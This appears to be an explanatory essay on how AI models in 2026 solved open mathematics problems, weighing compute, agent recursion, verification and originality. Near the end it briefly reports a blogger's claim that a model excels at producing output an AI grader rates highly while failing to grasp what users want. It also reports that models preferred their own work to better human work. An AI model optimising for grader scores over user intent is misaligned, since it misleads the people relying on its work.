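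These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. They also suggest that the models did more than search for examples. A loop like AlphaEvolve's is good at finding counterexamples, because a program can score each candidate and keep the near misses. But only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the rest were general proofs, and it is much harder to write a program that usefully scores an unfinished proof.

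### Which ingredient deserves the credit

The amount of agent recursion behind these results varied enormously. According to Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours in September, or about 880,000 agent-hours, on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The October results needed an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. They point out that this rules out teams of 10,000 agents. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding solutions to ten problems at about $2,000.

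New mathematics therefore doesn't generally require large teams, although some problems may. The exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure included the October result about the zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the zeta result needed far more than three hours of computing. We can't tell whether the hardest problems required more elaborate methods or OpenAI put more resources into the problems it cared about most.

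A single agent with a single prompt still does a lot of recursion through written steps, since it may write millions of tokens. In Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport stresses this recursion when discussing another OpenAI result, the disproof of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. Newport describes the model as tuned to think out loud at length, which gives it something like a memory. This explanation is plausible and fits the theorems about what written steps add, but nobody has published a test of the same model on the same problems without written steps.

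The model may also run a small version of AlphaEvolve's loop in its written steps, proposing an argument, looking for mistakes and revising it. thezvi infers from the published reasoning that the model spent much of its effort on verification. However, OpenAI published reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues describe it as a compressed summary of the attempts. The published reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how the model divided its time, and even weaker evidence that checking led to its success.

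Recursion also occurred between papers, even though most papers came from a single prompt. The proof about equations in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers cite the zeta result.

Other ingredients could explain the success equally well. Mathematicians wrote the literature that the models trained on, and number theorist Ana Caraiani, quoted by Life.ru, considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely an achievement of human thought because the AI relied on structures that people had created. Reinforcement learning must have mattered too. In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on school problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes part of OpenAI's progress since then to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.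 To find out whether the freedom to form internal representations mattered, researchers would have to look inside the models that found the proofs, and those models are not public.

Even basic facts about method can be hard to establish. OpenAI says that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replies that people should treat this as unverified until they can run the model themselves. The proofs can be correct even if OpenAI's claim is wrong, but any conclusion about what produced them depends on it. Similarly, Epoch AI says that when AI solves one of Erdős's problems, outsiders usually don't know how many people tried it, which models they used, how they organised the agents or how much computing they used. It responded with a benchmark of 68 of these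 problems with computer-checked answers, so that researchers can compare methods on the same questions.

Failed attempts matter because a large team gets many tries. If a single run has a 9% chance of solving a problem, ten runs that never communicate have a 61% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.91^10). A team of ten agents that solves it 61% of the time has gained nothing from working together. To show that interaction helped, researchers would have to compare the team with the same number of separate runs, using the same model and the same total number of tokens. No published comparison of this kind covers the 2026 results.

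### Why the same kind of model can look unoriginal

Results from ordinary research work are very different. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six recent models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the results against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

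Reusing ideas doesn't prevent a model from proving a new theorem. Leech and colleagues write that the October paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers have a given property) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A proof like this is new, but its central idea may be a new combination of known parts. Two mathematicians could therefore disagree about how original the paper is if one judges the theorem and the other judges the method.

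Failures also matter more in one kind of work than in the other. OpenAI's model made no progress on roughly nine out of ten problems, but the release was still historic because people could set those attempts aside. An employee would soon lose their job if nine out of ten of their reports were unusable.

A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful here if its work is checked reliably, as when a model trains on its own filtered answers. If one draft in ten is good, a perfect checker will find it, but a judge that can't tell good drafts from bad ones will pick a good one only 10% of the time, however many drafts there are. Lean is close to a perfect checker for proofs, but no such program can decide which finding in a dataset matters most. If the model has to be the judge and prefers its own work to better work, letting it propose and select for more rounds may bring little improvement,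 and it may even stop at its first attempt.

This explanation also fits a complaint from users. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but often fails to work out what the user wants. This is one blogger's assessment, but we might expect this behaviour from a model that learned mostly from scores.

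Whether answers can be checked doesn't explain every difference in models' performance between subjects. Programmers can test software automatically, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and only 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Tests usually cover only part of what makes software good, and companies may also have chosen to train more on mathematics.

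A proof checker can't verify that a problem has been stated correctly. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, listed 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, in Tom's Guide, explains that some of these were valid proofs of the wrong statement, because the question had been mistranslated into Lean. Others were already known results, and many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences rather than from the famous unsolved questions. Even with hundreds of agents and an excellent checker, people still had to decide which answers were worth having.
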